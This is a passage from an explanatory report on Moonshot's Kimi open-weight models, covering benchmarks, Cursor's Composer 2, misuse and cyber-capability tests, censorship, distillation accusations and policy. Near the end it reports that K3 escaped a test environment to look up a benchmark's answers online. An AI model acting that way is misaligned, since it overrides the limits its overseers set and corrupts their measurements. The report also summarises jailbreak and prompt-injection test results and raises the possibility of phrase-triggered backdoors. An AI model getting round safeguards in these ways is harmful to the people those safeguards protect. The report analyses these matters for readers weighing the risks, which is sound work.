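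Artificial Analysis's tests support that objection. K3 came third on its overall index, the highest place for any open model but behind two closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) also published these ratings from GDPval-AA v2, a test of agentic tasks:

| Model | Weights | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 1760 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 1668 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 1600 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 1514 |
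| GPT-5.5 | closed | 1494 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 1190 |

These are Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, K3 would win about 60 per cent of comparisons with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and 37 per cent with its successor, Fable 5. K3 did lead on one of Artificial Analysis's tests, which covers automating office software, with 53 per cent.

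Ratings of this kind omit some things that paying users care about. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach spent $7.18 on a trial and estimated that the same traffic would have cost $11.96 with Opus 4.8 and $23.92 with Fable 5. He still preferred Opus for difficult work because it handled ambiguity better and was better at stopping when it should.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as promised. Their size, 1.56 terabytes, made the hardware problem worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade aimed at financial research, 3D modelling and programming, followed on 23 October, and its weights on 4 November. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released new models since July, so K3's distance from Fable 5 no longer measures the current gap.

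### American products built on the successors

The best-documented commercial use of Kimi's weights involves K2.5. In March 2026 Cursor, the American maker of an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 without saying what it was based on. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn intercepted the editor's network traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving it out of the announcement was a mistake, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*.

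Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it said it was proud to "provide the foundation" and that this was the kind of use it wanted for open models. It added that Cursor accessed K2.5 through the American hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat nevertheless said that Cursor may at first have failed to meet the licence's requirement to display the model's name.

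Cursor then described its methods in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It had chosen K2.5 after comparing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's changing state, how much programming knowledge they had, and how efficiently they ran. Cursor first trained K2.5 on a large amount of additional text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of its editor, changing all of the model's weights.

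This stage also trained the model to summarise its own work when a task involved more text than it could hold at once. The reward for completing the task applied to the summaries too, so the model learned which details to keep. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5. A customer who could use a closed model only through its paid interface could not have retrained it this way.

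Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The later training depended on what the base could already do, so these shares don't measure how much K2.5 contributed to Composer 2's ability. The investor Tunguz attributed Cursor's choice of K2.5 to its being newer than the alternatives. It was eight weeks old, while OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, was eight months old. VentureBeat added that gpt-oss uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with K2.5's 32 billion. Both explanations are plausible, but they are outsiders' inferences.

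Other American companies have since built on Kimi models more openly. Cognition used K3 as a basis for its programming agent, Devin. The legal software company Harvey worked with Fireworks to train a version of K3 for legal work, called Tenet, and Fireworks also built its own model, Ember-1, on K3. Cursor kept K2.5 as the base for Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes as rivalling Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. However, Cursor announced that it was training its next, much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation.

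## What are the arguments over relying on Chinese open-weight models?

### Misuse

Cursor could retrain K2.5 to suit its editor because Moonshot had published the weights. Other people can use published weights to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer of a closed model can ban an abusive customer or add a filter when it discovers a problem. Moonshot can take these steps on its own service but not on other people's computers, and it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

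Moonshot did train K2 to refuse. Its staff wrote requests on subjects such as violence and fraud, one language model kept rewriting them to get past the refusals, and another judged whether it had succeeded. Bai and colleagues then tested the finished K2 alongside three other open models. They generated hostile prompts automatically with a program called Promptfoo, on subjects ranging from hate speech to weapons. For each subject and type of attack they used only three prompts, or six where both English and Chinese were possible. People also reviewed the answers, with the same reviewer judging all the cases in a test set. These are the percentages of criminal requests that each model handled safely:

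| Type of attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 100 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Prompt injection (inserted instructions) | 75.8 | 91.7 | 69.7 | 98.5 |
| Repeated automatic rewording | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Gradual pressure over several turns | 56.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |

K2 passed every direct request but failed nearly half the time under gradual pressure, where Qwen3 did slightly better and the DeepSeek models did worse. These results are based on few prompts. The category covers eleven kinds of crime, so at six prompts each there would be 66, of which K2 would have passed 37 and Qwen3 39. That difference is too small to show which model is safer.

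The test included no closed models, so it can't show whether K2 was easier to misuse than they were. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts lost their meaning after repeated rewriting, so a model could pass without having resisted a harmful request. They measured whether K2 refused, not how useful its help would have been to a criminal. Usefulness matters more for an open model, because somebody can train it to stop refusing.

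When Kimi K3 appeared, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A second test used 41 real faults in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 faults on average.

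K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public can't do that. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way through, so the single success shows only that K3 can attack small, badly protected systems once someone has given it a way in.

K3's successor was much better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that this ability rose steadily as training continued. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both when training the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, allowing three attempts at each. The released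 version exploited 81 per cent of them, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the security material and tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, K3 had exploited 33.3 per cent and DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, 85.7 per cent.

Further training had therefore raised the score by 57 points, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. Filtering does have an advantage over refusals, because training a model to stop refusing doesn't give it knowledge it never had, although whoever trains it could add security material. But a model that exploits four out of five faults has plenty of knowledge left.

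Moonshot defended the release of K3.1 Pro by saying in its announcement that it did not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Its evidence comes from an internal test that outsiders cannot repeat. Moonshot's principle also sets no upper limit on danger, since it allows open models to become more dangerous as closed ones do. One of the company's founders had suggested in 2025 that it might close a model that was too dangerous, but it published K3.1 Pro's weights.

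Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. They can run the model on private code without sending it to anyone, and researchers can test it without the developer's permission. The K3 assessment partly supports this last point. The two institutes tested K3 before its weights were public, and the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests. Still, a defender has to find a fault, fix it and get everyone to install the fix, while an attacker only has to find one that somebody hasn't fixed. Wide access helps both, and nobody has measured which side gains more from Kimi.

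### Political content and security

CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025. To measure political censorship, it asked the model questions in four languages and calculated what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26 per cent in Chinese, as high as for a version of DeepSeek-R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English it was 7 per cent, and CAISI found very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

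The score counts agreement with official positions, so it may miss answers that leave something out. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips and is hardly neutral about Chinese AI. But an agency looking only for bad news would have had little reason to publish the low English score. A company will seldom run into the problem if it uses K2 Thinking to write software in English, but probably will if it uses the model to answer Chinese speakers' questions about history or politics.

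K2 Thinking's results were weaker in CAISI's tests than in Moonshot's. It fixed 56.2 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5 and 66.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, it scored 40 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests, by 93.1 to 91.8. CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

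Data security depends mainly on where the model runs. A company that runs the weights on its own servers, using standard programs such as those NVIDIA lists for K2 Thinking, doesn't have to send Moonshot anything. If it rents the model from an American host, it has to trust that host with its data. Only customers of Moonshot's own app or paid interface give their text to Moonshot.

In September 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of passing their customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presenting Claude's answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic said this had exposed sensitive military and government data. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) names Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the accused and describes the exposed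 data as belonging to Chinese users. If the allegation is true, it is a reason to avoid Moonshot's hosted service, but it does not apply to people who run the weights themselves.

Running the weights privately leaves other risks. NVIDIA lists K2 Thinking's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't check what went into the model. Someone could in principle train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then write faulty code. CAISI's published evaluation of K2 Thinking does not cover this. Users of closed American models can't rule it out by inspection either, and they have no weights to examine.

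An agent may also give away information when someone manipulates it, wherever it runs. In Moonshot's own safety test, K2 protected private information in 77 per cent of cases when software repeatedly reworded the prompts, while the other three models did so in at least 93 per cent. The gap is about five prompts out of 30, but a company planning to connect K2 to customer records would want to repeat the test. The company would also have to contain the agent. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

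### Distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, 13 million to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had bought access through resellers who ran large networks of accounts.

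In the alleged campaign, Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different kinds. It concentrated on tool use, programming, data analysis, controlling a computer and understanding images, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's chains of reasoning. Anthropic said it identified Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish that data, so outsiders cannot check the identification.

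Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also supports export controls on chips, and it used the accusation to argue that Chinese progress depends partly on American models and so doesn't prove the controls have failed. Just Security similarly wrote that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Even if that is right, Moonshot's engineering contributed to K2's efficiency. Other developers have adopted MuonClip, which they could not have done if that efficiency came only from copied answers.

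Distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when developers distill their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The complaint about fraudulent accounts is clearer, because using them would have broken Anthropic's terms of service whatever Moonshot did with the answers.

It is unclear whether any of this involved K2. Anthropic named no version of Kimi and gave no dates for Moonshot's campaign. Some of the capabilities Moonshot targeted fit other models better, since the original K2 could not process images and did not write out long chains of reasoning. Bai and colleagues name K1.5 and specialised in-house models as the sources of K2's example answers, which counts against direct copying. But they do not explain how Moonshot trained the in-house models, or which language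 models played the users and judges in its simulations. Claude's answers could have reached K2 indirectly, but there is no public evidence that they did.

At 10,000 tokens each, which is a generous guess, the 3.4 million alleged exchanges with Claude would total 34 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text in K2's initial training. That is too little to supply most of a model's general knowledge. But Moonshot taught K2 to use tools with only tens of thousands of simulated examples, so a few million good answers could make a large difference at that later stage.

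Later accusations clearly concern models newer than K2. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. That model did not exist when Moonshot trained K2. In September, Anthropic described five campaigns to distil Claude, totalling nearly 200 million exchanges. It attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba and said that a campaign linked to Moonshot had used Claude to analyse surveillance-camera images, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation later that month.

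The general charge is more credible because a second company, OpenAI, has also made it, although OpenAI is a competitor too. According to Caixin, China's Commerce Ministry said the American officials' charges of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law. This general denial doesn't address the details about accounts and staff profiles.

The practical risk for a company considering Kimi is that future versions may improve more slowly if American developers succeed in cutting off Moonshot's access to their models. The weights the company already has will work as well as before, wherever Moonshot got its training examples.

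### Dependence and policy

Some well-known American companies now rely on Kimi for part of their work. Besides Cursor, these include the delivery company DoorDash, whose chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said it gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6 (Fortune, 2026). A committee of the US House of Representatives has questioned DoorDash and Cursor's maker about their use of Chinese models. The American start-up Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling, and didn't need false accounts to do so because the weights are public.

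These examples don't show that American business as a whole depends on Kimi. A month after K2 Thinking's release, CAISI found that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face less than 5 per cent as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss over the same period, and a tenth as often as DeepSeek-R1. Downloads are a crude measure, and K2 Thinking was much harder to run than gpt-oss, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

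Customers also depend less on the developer of an open model than on the developer of a closed one. Moonshot can't switch off a copy that runs on a customer's servers, raise its price or replace it with a version the customer likes less. But it can stop publishing new models or attach stricter terms to them, as it did for large hosting companies with K3. A customer who has built a product around Kimi would then have to stay with an ageing model or move to another one and repeat much of the retraining.

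Supporters of American open models want to offer these freedoms without the political and legal complications. A business could keep its data at home and retrain the model as it liked, without expecting questions from Congress. But in late 2025 the American model gpt-oss was weaker at coding. It repaired 42.6 per cent of the faults in CAISI's run of SWE-bench Verified, nearly 14 points less than K2 Thinking, although it did better on Cybench. Discouraging the use of Chinese models without offering a comparable alternative would have pushed some developers towards worse tools or back to closed ones.

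The US government has also tried to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

A shortage of chips can also push a developer to make better use of the ones it has. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that limited computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune reports. Efficiency can make up for some of the shortage, but Moonshot also needs chips to run the experiments that lead to efficiency gains.

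Yang and Chinese state media present open models as something the whole world can build on. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. K2 comes close to this, because a university in Brazil and a bank in Germany can both download the weights without taking anything from each other, and the licence requires something in return only from the very largest businesses. But the cost of the hardware keeps many people from running it themselves.

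The comparison works less well for K3, because large hosting companies need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to it. Public goods also tend to be underfunded, since people can benefit from them without paying. Moonshot pays to train each new Kimi model, and businesses that use the weights for free don't help fund the next one.
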